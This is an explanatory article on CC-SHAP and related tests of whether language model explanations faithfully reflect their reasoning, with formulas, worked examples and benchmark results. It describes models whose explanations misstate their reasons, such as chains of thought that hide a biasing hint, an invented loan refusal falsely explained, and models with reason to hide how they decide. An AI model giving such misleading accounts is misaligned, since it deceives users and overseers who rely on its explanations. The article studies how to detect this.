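# CC-SHAP: measuring self-consistency between language model answers and their explanations

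## What do tests of a model's explanations measure?

CC-SHAP is a score for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It compares the words of a question that drive a model's answer with the words that drive the model's explanation of that answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced it at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, both of Heidelberg University, joined the score to a criticism of earlier work. Other researchers had proposed tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the process by which the model reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency instead: whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They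 say the same of CC-SHAP, although they think it comes closer to faithfulness than its predecessors. (Elsewhere in the field, "self-consistency" is the name of a method that samples several answers and takes a majority vote. That method plays no part here.)

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A language model can justify its answer after giving it, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation, or write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. In both cases, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates all its text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the computation that produced the answer.

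Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that later tests rely on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They warned that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. They also concluded that people should not grade faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Because any explanation simplifies, they doubted that perfect faithfulness was attainable and called for measuring it by degree rather than as yes or no.

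More plausible explanations may still tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as graded by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them affect the output. But the sample was small, and such a correlation is little help in judging whether a single convincing explanation is faithful.

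### The earlier tests

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer, so testers look for signs that an explanation is wrong. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked for these signs in how a model uses its input. They trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to give an answer and an explanation together. One of their questions was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the correct option was "have fun". If the word "friends" matters a great deal to that answer, it should also matter to the explanation.

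To check this, Wiegreffe and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each input token would change the output. They blanked out the tokens that mattered most to the answer, retrained the model, and measured how much worse the explanations became. They then blanked out the tokens that mattered most to the explanation and measured the effect on the answers. Both times, the damage was greater than when they blanked out random tokens. They named this property feature importance agreement, and it is the direct forerunner of CC-SHAP. They also added random noise to the input and found that answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. Both results describe whole datasets, so neither can be used to judge a single explanation.

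In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced a test now known as Counterfactual Edits. They insert words into the input until the model's answer changes, then check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. In one example, a model judged the statement "A tall person in a suit" to be "neutral" with respect to a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. When the testers changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer. The most thorough search found such failures in up to 59 percent of test instances.

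Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test's result depends on the quality of the edit and on whether the model understands the edited text, neither of which the test checks. They also object that it looks only for verbatim mentions. This mattered little in the original experiments, because Atanasova and colleagues read 800 instances by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words. The objection applies more to modern chat models, which rephrase freely.

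Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input from the reasons in a model's explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. In one example, a model had explained a "neutral" verdict by writing that people talking does not mean they are having a chat. The new input had "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the statement to judge. The model now answered that the first implies the second, so the explanation failed the test.

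This input reconstruction test assumes that the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already found that assumption doubtful for commonsense questions, where a model that saw only human-written explanations did 6 to 12 percentage points worse than one that also saw the question. The gap was about one point on the sentence-pair task of the example, so the assumption is reasonable there. The test also needs hand-written rules for each dataset, and Atanasova and colleagues could not write any for one of their three datasets.

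The best-known test for chains of thought comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). They add a biasing feature to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. The test is informative only when the model switches. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a weak model such as GPT-2, which hardly reacts to edits of its input, looks faithful on tests of this type. Strong models now cause the same problem because they ignore the cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary of that work, they report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

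In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question unchanged and corrupted the model's reasoning in four ways. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Corruption | What the testers do | Sign of unfaithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut the chain off after each sentence | The answer stays the same | Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three school-science tasks, over 60% on algebra problems |
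| Adding Mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | Almost the same ranking of tasks |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy drops, which would suggest information hidden in the wording | Accuracy barely moved |
| Filler Tokens | Replace the chain with rows of dots | Accuracy rises, which would suggest hidden computation | No rise |

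In one of the algebra problems, 30 percent of a fictional population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the testers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the middle of its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options. It then picked 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2, so it was evidently using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

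Parcalabescu and Frank object that testing a model with these corruptions presupposes that it needs its chain of thought. A model that already knows the answer can ignore a corrupted chain, and the original chain may still have been an accurate account of its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on the algebra problems, but changed it by only about minus 5 to plus 4 points on the other seven tasks. On the easiest science questions the model scored 96 percent with or without reasoning, so we learn very little from an unchanged answer there. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except algebra, even though reasoning added only one point of accuracy. The corruptions can therefore detect that a chain of thought influences a model's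 answers even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

These tests detect whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which Mayne and colleagues call causal faithfulness. They use "explanatory faithfulness" for whether the text describes the reasoning, regardless of the text's own effect. An explanation can be faithful in one sense but not the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a biasing hint. One of its checks takes chains that failed Turpin and colleagues' test, replaces each with three dots, and counts the chain as faithful if the answer then changes. A chain that passes did influence the answer, but it still left out the hint, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the hint.

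### The argument that the tests measure self-consistency

Individual tests have their own faults, but Parcalabescu and Frank also make an argument against all of them. They start from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the process inside the model. The tests compare outputs instead, either an answer before and after an edit or an answer and its accompanying text. None of them examines the model's weights or the circuits they form.

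A model's answer and explanation can agree even if different processes produced them. A model might answer "contradiction" because the statement contains the word "not", a shortcut it picked up in training, and then write a sensible comparison of the two sentences because it has seen many such comparisons. The answer and explanation would agree on every edit the testers tried. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the possibility in 2020 that a large model could learn to answer well and explain well without drawing on shared information in its parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore conclude that agreement between outputs establishes self-consistency but not faithfulness.

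They add that passing the tests is always provisional, because the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare the testers to police officers who question a suspect for hours, and want something more like a lie detector, which picks up signals the suspect cannot easily suppress. Researchers also cannot check the tests against known cases, because there are no explanations whose faithfulness is certain, and the tests disagree with each other on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

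The argument is sound for post-hoc explanations and output comparisons, but it fits two of the earlier tests less well. Feature importance agreement uses gradients, which depend on the network's weights, so it is not purely a comparison of outputs. A chain of thought is an input to the answer as well as an output of the model. When Lanham and colleagues alter the chain and the answer changes, they show that the text helped cause the answer, which is more than agreement. This leaves open whether the text had its effect through its stated meaning, and they ran the paraphrasing test to address that question.

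Parcalabescu and Frank treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The argument shows that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is harder to defend, and they remark that a model could use shared parameters to produce contradictory answers. If so, a contradiction between outputs does not prove that different processes produced them, or that the explanation is false. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word may work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. In the blue suit example, if "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", the explanation about tall men would correctly report what the new answer rested on but still fail the test. Inconsistency is evidence against an explanation, often good evidence, but a faithful explanation can be inconsistent by these tests.

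Parcalabescu and Frank first posted the paper in November 2023 as *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations*. They added "or Self-consistency" for the published version, which brought the title closer to the paper's argument. The abstract had already made the argument about self-consistency under the earlier title.

The criticism was less new to the people who built the tests than its tone suggests. Atanasova and colleagues treated a failure on their test as a sign of unfaithfulness, but warned that a model with a perfect score could still give unfaithful explanations. Their limitations section also allowed that an explanation that fails may be faithful in other respects. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote that their measurements address "only necessary and not sufficient properties". Lanham and colleagues meant each corruption to rule out one kind of failure, and named as a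 key limitation that they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank added a common name for what the tests measure, self-consistency, and argued that a test of faithfulness must look inside the model.

### Faithfulness as predictability

Mayne and colleagues reject that demand. They argue that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. If a model's explanation for finding no heart disease is that the patient is young, an observer should expect a different answer for an older patient, and can test this without examining the model's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg describe earlier work on the same idea, in which people tried to simulate a model's decisions from its explanations.

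The 2026 study puts language models in the observer's place. A reference model answers a question and explains its answer. A predictor model then sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and guesses how the reference model will answer the second one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

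$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The explanations added 9.55 of the 27.5 points needed to reach 100 percent, which gives an NSG of about 35 percent. A score of zero means that explanations do not improve predictions, and a negative score means that they make predictions worse.

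Mayne and colleagues took questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and turned each into a yes-or-no prediction about a person or a choice between two actions. They paired each question with a real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided the odd sentences that random insertions produce and gave 7,000 pairs. They tested 18 models, from Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with NSG between 11 and 37 percent. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably do better.

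NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 43 percent on a diabetes dataset and 6 percent on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where some smaller models' explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 6 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it contradicted this explanation by swerving into the men.

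Some of the measured gain also reflects bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted a changed answer too often, and explanations partly corrected this. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

A more serious worry is that any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. In every family, roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the reasoning being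 explained. In the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with borrowed ones.

By Parcalabescu and Frank's standard, NSG is another comparison of outputs, and a well-informed outsider could supply most of what raises its score. It may still be enough for a doctor who wants to know what would change a model's diagnosis. It is less useful when a model has a reason to hide how it decides, the case that leads Parcalabescu and Frank to want to examine its internals. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether faithfulness in their benign setting is evidence of faithfulness in that case.

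## How is CC-SHAP calculated?

CC-SHAP measures how much each token of a question contributed to the model's answer and how much it contributed to the model's explanation. This gives two lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between them. CC-SHAP builds on an earlier measure, feature importance agreement, but Parcalabescu and Frank use Shapley values instead of gradients and score each explanation separately.

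### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the input tokens, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to one particular output token. To find out what an input token contributes, a researcher can run the model with and without it and compare the two probabilities. The difference depends on which other tokens the model can see, so the Shapley value averages it over every combination of the others. *SHAP Values as Shapley Values*, an online tutorial, gives the standard formula, which reads as follows for a language model:

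$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)\big]$$

N is the number of input tokens, S is a set of tokens that doesn't include token j, and val(S) is the probability the model assigns to the output token given only the tokens in S. The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model labels the phrase "not good" as positive or negative. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 when both words are hidden, 0.6 when only "not" is visible, 0.1 when only "good" is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. Adding "not" therefore raises the probability by 0.1 if "good" is hidden and by 0.8 if it is visible. The average of these two increases, 0.45, is the Shapley value of "not". The same calculation for "good" gives −0.05. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the probabilities with both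 words visible and with both hidden. Shapley values always add up to this difference. Tokens with equal effects also get equal values, and a token with no effect gets zero.

The formula in the CC-SHAP paper has a small error. Its weight contains (N−1)! where the standard weight has N!, which makes every value N times too large. In the example, "not" and "good" would get 0.90 and −0.10, which add up to 0.80 instead of 0.40. This contradicts the paper's statement that the contributions sum to the change in the prediction. The error doesn't affect the scores, because the next step divides each value by the total and the extra factor cancels.

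Computing exact values is impractical for all but the shortest inputs, because a question of just 30 tokens has 2³⁰ possible masked versions, more than a billion. For an input of p tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 masked versions at random. That makes 61 for this question, or about two runs of the model per estimated value. They do this with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Their published code for a later study contains a modified copy of the SHAP library, according to the *CC SHAP VLM* project page.

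The results also depend on how the researchers hide a token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, which extends the measure to models that take images, mention deleting or masking tokens as options. Either way, the model responds to an incomplete question, and its responses may be a poor guide to how it processes the intact one. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether Shapley values are suitable for interpreting models. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes a 2020 exchange in which Kumar and colleagues called them an awkward fit for this purpose. Chen and colleagues replied that the general approach is sound and that users have to work out which variety suits their problem.

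### From Shapley values to a score

An answer such as "B" may be a single token, but an explanation has dozens, and each has its own set of Shapley values. To make them comparable, Parcalabescu and Frank turn them into contribution ratios. For each output token t, they divide the Shapley value of every input token by the sum of the absolute values:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

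They then average each input token's ratios over all the tokens of the explanation, which leaves one list for the answer, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{C(P) \cdot C(E)}{\lVert C(P) \rVert \, \lVert C(E) \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and −1 if every contribution to the answer has an equal and opposite contribution to the explanation. Here is an invented example with three input tokens and an explanation of two tokens:

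| | Input token 1 | Input token 2 | Input token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Answer, contribution ratios | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| First explanation token, ratios | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second explanation token, ratios | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Explanation, average ratios | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Multiplying each of the answer's ratios by the explanation's matching average and adding the products gives 0.18 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.28. As vectors, the two lists have lengths √0.44 and √0.34, and dividing 0.28 by the product of these lengths gives about 0.72.

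Input token 3 influenced both explanation tokens, but in opposite directions, so its contributions cancel out in the average. Averaging also gives every explanation token the same weight, whether it is "the" or a word that states the reason. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this fair but say in the later study that they cannot show it is better than the alternatives. A related problem arises when an explanation token hardly depends on the question. Dividing tiny values by their tiny sum produces large ratios, and enough such tokens could ruin the average. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for these cases, which they describe as very rare.

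For a post-hoc explanation, the model's input contains the question, its own answer and a request such as "Why did you choose (B)?". The answer and the request also influence the explanation, but they were not in the input when the model chose its answer, so Parcalabescu and Frank compare only the contributions of the original question's tokens. A like-for-like comparison requires this, but it leaves out how much the explanation depends on the answer. A model could therefore generate its explanation mostly from its answer, as a justification for it, and still score well if the question's tokens contributed to the explanation in similar proportions to their contributions to the answer.

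For a chain of thought, the formulas are the same, with the reasoning in place of the explanation. The result is harder to interpret because the chain comes before the answer and affects it. For example, the "24" in a maths problem may affect the answer only through the calculation the model wrote down. The Shapley values will miss that influence if the chain stays fixed while the testers mask the question, and the formulas don't specify whether it does.

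Pârcălăbescu, the first author of the CC-SHAP paper, gives real examples in a 2024 dissertation, *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers*. Asked where books can be read, the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B chose "on a shelf" over a table or a backpack, explained that people usually store books on shelves, and scored −0.20. GPT-2 chose the same answer, explained it by repeating "It's easy to read", and scored −0.13. CC-SHAP compares how a model uses the question when answering and when explaining, and doesn't measure the quality of the explanation.

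### Advantages and costs

Several of the advantages that Parcalabescu and Frank claim for CC-SHAP follow from this design. The score is continuous, so it can separate a slight mismatch from a complete one, whereas most earlier tests only pass or fail an explanation. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation mentions an inserted word in paraphrased form. The contribution ratios also show which tokens the model used differently for the answer and the explanation. The measure produces informative scores even for GPT-2, on which the older tests fail because its output is insensitive to edits.

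CC-SHAP does use edited inputs, although the CC-SHAP paper also says it needs none. Nobody has to write an insertion or train a helper model to find one, but a question with half its tokens masked is still an edited question. SHAP involves running the model on many altered inputs and recording the output probabilities. This gives more detail than checking whether the answer changed, but it still measures only the model's behaviour, without examining its weights.

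CC-SHAP is slow because it runs the model many times. In the paper's experiments, it took about four minutes per example, compared with three for the Paraphrasing test, which is slowed by a helper model, and much less for tests that run the model only twice. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take about four weeks. Models that take images are slower still, at 7 to 25 minutes per example on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor. CC-SHAP also requires access to output probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. The experiments cover only openly available models.

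### Does a faithful explanation have to use the input as the answer did?

Parcalabescu and Frank explicitly base CC-SHAP on the premise that input tokens must contribute to a faithful explanation in about the same way as they contributed to the answer. This is plausible in simple cases. For example, if the word "not" decided the answer but had no influence on the explanation, the explanation probably left something out.

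The Shapley values for an explanation measure what caused the model to write those words, not what the words claim. For example, a model might refuse a loan mainly because of the applicant's birthplace, then explain that the birthplace played no part in the decision. The model probably wouldn't have written this if the application gave no birthplace, so the same tokens drive both the refusal and the explanation. CC-SHAP would therefore give this false explanation a high score.

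A true explanation can also score low. Suppose a model approves a loan because of the applicant's high income and despite a past bankruptcy, with contribution ratios of 0.6 for "income" and −0.4 for "bankruptcy". It truthfully explains that the income outweighed the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy made approval less likely but made this explanation more likely, so both of the explanation's ratios are positive, say 0.5 each, and CC-SHAP is only 0.20. An explanation that mentioned only the income, with ratios of 1 and 0, would have scored 0.83.

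Comparing absolute values would fix this case, since the full explanation would score 0.98, but it would also remove the difference between evidence for an answer and evidence against it. Both loan examples are invented, and nobody knows how common such cases are in practice, but they show that the premise is a rule of thumb and not a strict requirement.

### Cosine or rank correlation

Parcalabescu and Frank chose cosine similarity without comparing it to other options. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) argues for Spearman rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by contribution. In the worked example above, the top two tokens switch places between the answer and the explanation, so the rank correlation is 0.5, while the cosine similarity is 0.72.

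The two measures can disagree much more than that. If the answer's ratios are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the explanation's are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the order is reversed and the rank correlation is −1, but the cosine is 0.76. Cosine similarity cannot be negative when all the contributions are positive. The weakness of rank correlation is that it gives unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones. If the answer's ratios are (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and the explanation's are (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04), one token dominates both and the cosine is above 0.99, but the rank correlation is zero because the four tokens that hardly matter are in reverse order.

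Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation to cosine because it separates explanations better. They sampled five explanations for each question in ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model. On average, the best of the five had a cosine only 0.01 higher than the worst, while the gap in rank correlation was 0.27. A wide spread is useful if it reflects real differences between explanations, but it could also come from noise in the order of tokens with tiny contributions. We can't tell which from the spread alone, without explanations whose faithfulness is known. The researchers do show examples in which the top-ranked explanation makes more sense. In one, the model had answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its top-ranked explanation was that wind fills sails, while the lowest-ranked focused on calm seas.

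### Training models towards a higher score

The 2025 study ultimately aimed to train models to be more self-consistent, which requires far more data than CC-SHAP can supply at four minutes per example, so Admoni and colleagues replaced SHAP with two methods that need less computation. LIME masks random sets of tokens, 500 times per output in this study, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They also scored the probability of each explanation as a whole instead of averaging over its tokens. With these changes, they collected 428,000 explanations for more than 85,000 answers by two LLaMA models on four multiple-choice datasets.

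For each question they took the explanations with the highest and lowest rank correlation and trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. They then measured the trained model in two roles: explaining the original model's answers, and explaining its own. These are the mean rank correlations on ECQA:

| Model | Method | Before training | Trained model explains original model's answers | Trained model explains its own answers |
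|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | LIG | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | LIG | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percent. Rank correlation under LIME also rose by 9.5 to 14.3 percent on two datasets that the models had not trained on, when the trained models explained their own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations alone made things worse, cutting the 8B model's mean from 0.182 to 0.107, so the contrast with a bad explanation seems to matter.

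The improvements are real but small, and the percentages in the paper can make them look larger. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the reported gain of 92.6 percent is a change in the average worst score from −0.019 to 0.018. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from another family, the worst score barely rose, from 0.1083 to 0.1087. In three of the four rows of the table, most of the gain appears only when the trained model also gives the answers. In those cases, training changed the basis of the answers as well as the explanations, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the original model answered as it did.

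There is also little evidence that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. When Admoni and colleagues trained models with LIG and measured them with LIME, the mean rank correlation never changed by more than 0.005. They conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance, and that self-consistency has several dimensions. They argue that the models did not learn to exploit quirks of one method, because training only on rank correlation also improved cosine similarity. But both measures were computed from the same LIME or LIG values, so a quirk in those values could raise both.

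More worryingly, LIME and LIG ranked the same explanation first out of five for about 20 percent of 10,880 ECQA questions, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, though the paper calls this moderate agreement. If the methods rank different explanations as the most self-consistent, training towards one of them gives no assurance about faithfulness.

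Such training could even do harm when leaving out the evidence against a decision raises the score, as in the bankruptcy example. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations from the original and trained models almost equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. An explanation that omits the bankruptcy would also have looked plausible to them.

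## What did the first experiments find?

Parcalabescu and Frank had no explanations of known faithfulness to test CC-SHAP on, so they compared it with the earlier tests. Nobody had run those tests on the same models and data before. Atanasova and colleagues used versions of T5, Turpin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and Lanham and colleagues did not name their model.

### The Comparative Consistency Bank

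The resulting benchmark, the Comparative Consistency Bank, covers 11 openly available models: LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and the much older GPT-2. Apart from GPT-2, each comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version, trained further to follow instructions.

Each model answered 100 questions from each of five multiple-choice tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In ComVE, it picks which of two statements is against common sense. The other three tasks come from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. In disambiguation QA, the model works out who a pronoun refers to. In causal judgement, it judges what caused an event, and in logical deduction, it puts five objects in order.

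Parcalabescu and Frank say they implemented eight existing tests, but they name only seven: Counterfactual Edits, input reconstruction, Turpin and colleagues' biasing test, and Lanham and colleagues' four corruptions. Running everything on one model and one task took 6 to 36 hours, which limited them to 100 questions per task.

The tests gave very different results for the same model. On e-SNLI, between 1 and 65 percent of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. Parcalabescu and Frank present such gaps as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. But the 65 percent is from Counterfactual Edits, which tests post-hoc explanations, and the 1 percent is from the biasing test, which tests chains of thought. A model's explanations of one kind could be much more faithful than those of the other.

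Some of the disagreement also comes from how the tests define a pass. A chain of thought passes Adding Mistakes if the answer changes, but it passes Paraphrasing if the answer stays the same. A model that changes its answer whenever its chain is altered will do well on Adding Mistakes and badly on Paraphrasing, and a model that ignores its chain will do the opposite. On e-SNLI, the two pass rates add up to between 80 and 105 percent for every model.

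In the extreme case, GPT-2's answers on e-SNLI never changed when the testers altered its chain of thought or suggested an answer. The same behaviour earned it 0 percent on Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes, but 100 percent on Paraphrasing and the biasing test. GPT-2 did react to inserted words, and 58 percent of its explanations passed Counterfactual Edits.

Many of the models could barely do the tasks. Random guessing scores 33 percent on e-SNLI, and only the chat versions of LLaMA 2 13B (44 percent) and Mistral (54 percent) beat that by more than 10 points. If a model does little better than guessing, there may not be much reasoning for its explanations to describe.

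### Scores for base and chat models

These are the average CC-SHAP scores for post-hoc explanations, with the base version first and the chat version second:

| Model | e-SNLI | Disambiguation QA | ComVE | Causal judgement | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 / 0.13 | −0.05 / 0.10 | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.14 / 0.08 | −0.11 / 0.02 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 / 0.15 | −0.03 / 0.25 | −0.04 / 0.02 | −0.27 / 0.13 | −0.10 / 0.15 |
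| Mistral 7B | −0.08 / 0.18 | −0.19 / 0.13 | −0.09 / 0.11 | −0.25 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 / 0.16 | −0.09 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| GPT-2 (base only) | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA 2 and Mistral, the chat version scored higher in all 15 comparisons, though on ComVE the difference for LLaMA 2 7B was only 0.01. With post-hoc explanations, the chat version of Falcon 40B scored lower on three of the five tasks, while that of Falcon 7B scored higher on all five. Parcalabescu and Frank describe Falcon as the exception, but for post-hoc explanations this is true only of the 40B model. With chains of thought, the chat version of Falcon 7B scored lower on four tasks.

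Parcalabescu and Frank say that instruction training increases self-consistency, but the difference could also arise because base models often fail to give an explanation at all. In one example from a 2023 preprint of the paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency*, the base LLaMA 2 13B had to justify an answer about where books can be read. It wrote one sentence about shelves, followed by instructions for a reading exercise. CC-SHAP averages over all of that text, including the instructions.

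Even the chat models' scores are low. The scale goes up to 1, but the highest of the 55 post-hoc averages is 0.26, and 48 of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. This may mean that all 11 models use the question very differently when answering and when explaining. It may also reflect errors in the Shapley values, which tend to pull the similarity towards zero, as each value is based on only about two runs of the model. Parcalabescu and Frank didn't measure what an unrelated explanation would score, so it is hard to know how good a score of 0.15 is.

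The highest average in the bank is 0.35, for GPT-2's chains of thought on ComVE. In one ComVE question, the model has to pick which is against common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. GPT-2's chain of thought consisted of "What is the problem?", "What is the solution?" and similar questions. It scored 0.43, while chains from four better models scored between 0.05 and 0.15. GPT-2's text describes no reasoning, so its high score can't be a sign of faithfulness.

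When CC-SHAP scores a chain of thought, it compares the chain with an answer that the model gave directly, without writing out any reasoning. In the lobster examples, GPT-2 and the base LLaMA 2 13B both chose the mountains when they answered directly and the ocean after their chains of thought. CC-SHAP therefore compared each chain with an answer that the chain didn't lead to.

Model size made no consistent difference between 7 and 40 billion parameters. The chat version of LLaMA 2 scored higher at 13 billion than at 7 billion on all five tasks, but the chat version of Falcon scored lower at 40 billion than at 7 billion on four of them. Parcalabescu and Frank say they could neither detect nor rule out a relationship between size and score. Their bank was poorly suited to finding one, because only two of its model families come in more than one size and all its 40-billion-parameter models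 are Falcons. Later studies did find a relationship.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* also averages CC-SHAP and the other tests into one ranking, which it advises readers to treat with caution. LLaMA 2 7B ranked among the most self-consistent models and Falcon 7B ranked last. Yet LLaMA 2 7B's post-hoc explanations have a negative average CC-SHAP score on every task, while Falcon 7B's have a positive one on four out of five. CC-SHAP has little influence on the ranking because converting its scale to 0–100 puts every average between 31 and 68. The conversion also turns a score of zero into 50, which may be why models seem to score higher on CC-SHAP than on the other tests. The paper tentatively attributes the higher scores to CC-SHAP being continuous.

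### Does CC-SHAP agree with Counterfactual Edits?

One of the paper's main findings is that CC-SHAP agrees with Counterfactual Edits more than with any other test. For each model and task, Parcalabescu and Frank calculated the correlation, across the 100 questions, between the CC-SHAP score and whether the explanation passed the test. For Counterfactual Edits, 23 of the 55 correlations are at least 0.1, which they treat as acceptable, and five are −0.1 or lower. Adding Mistakes comes second, with 16 correlations of at least 0.1 and 10 of −0.1 or lower.

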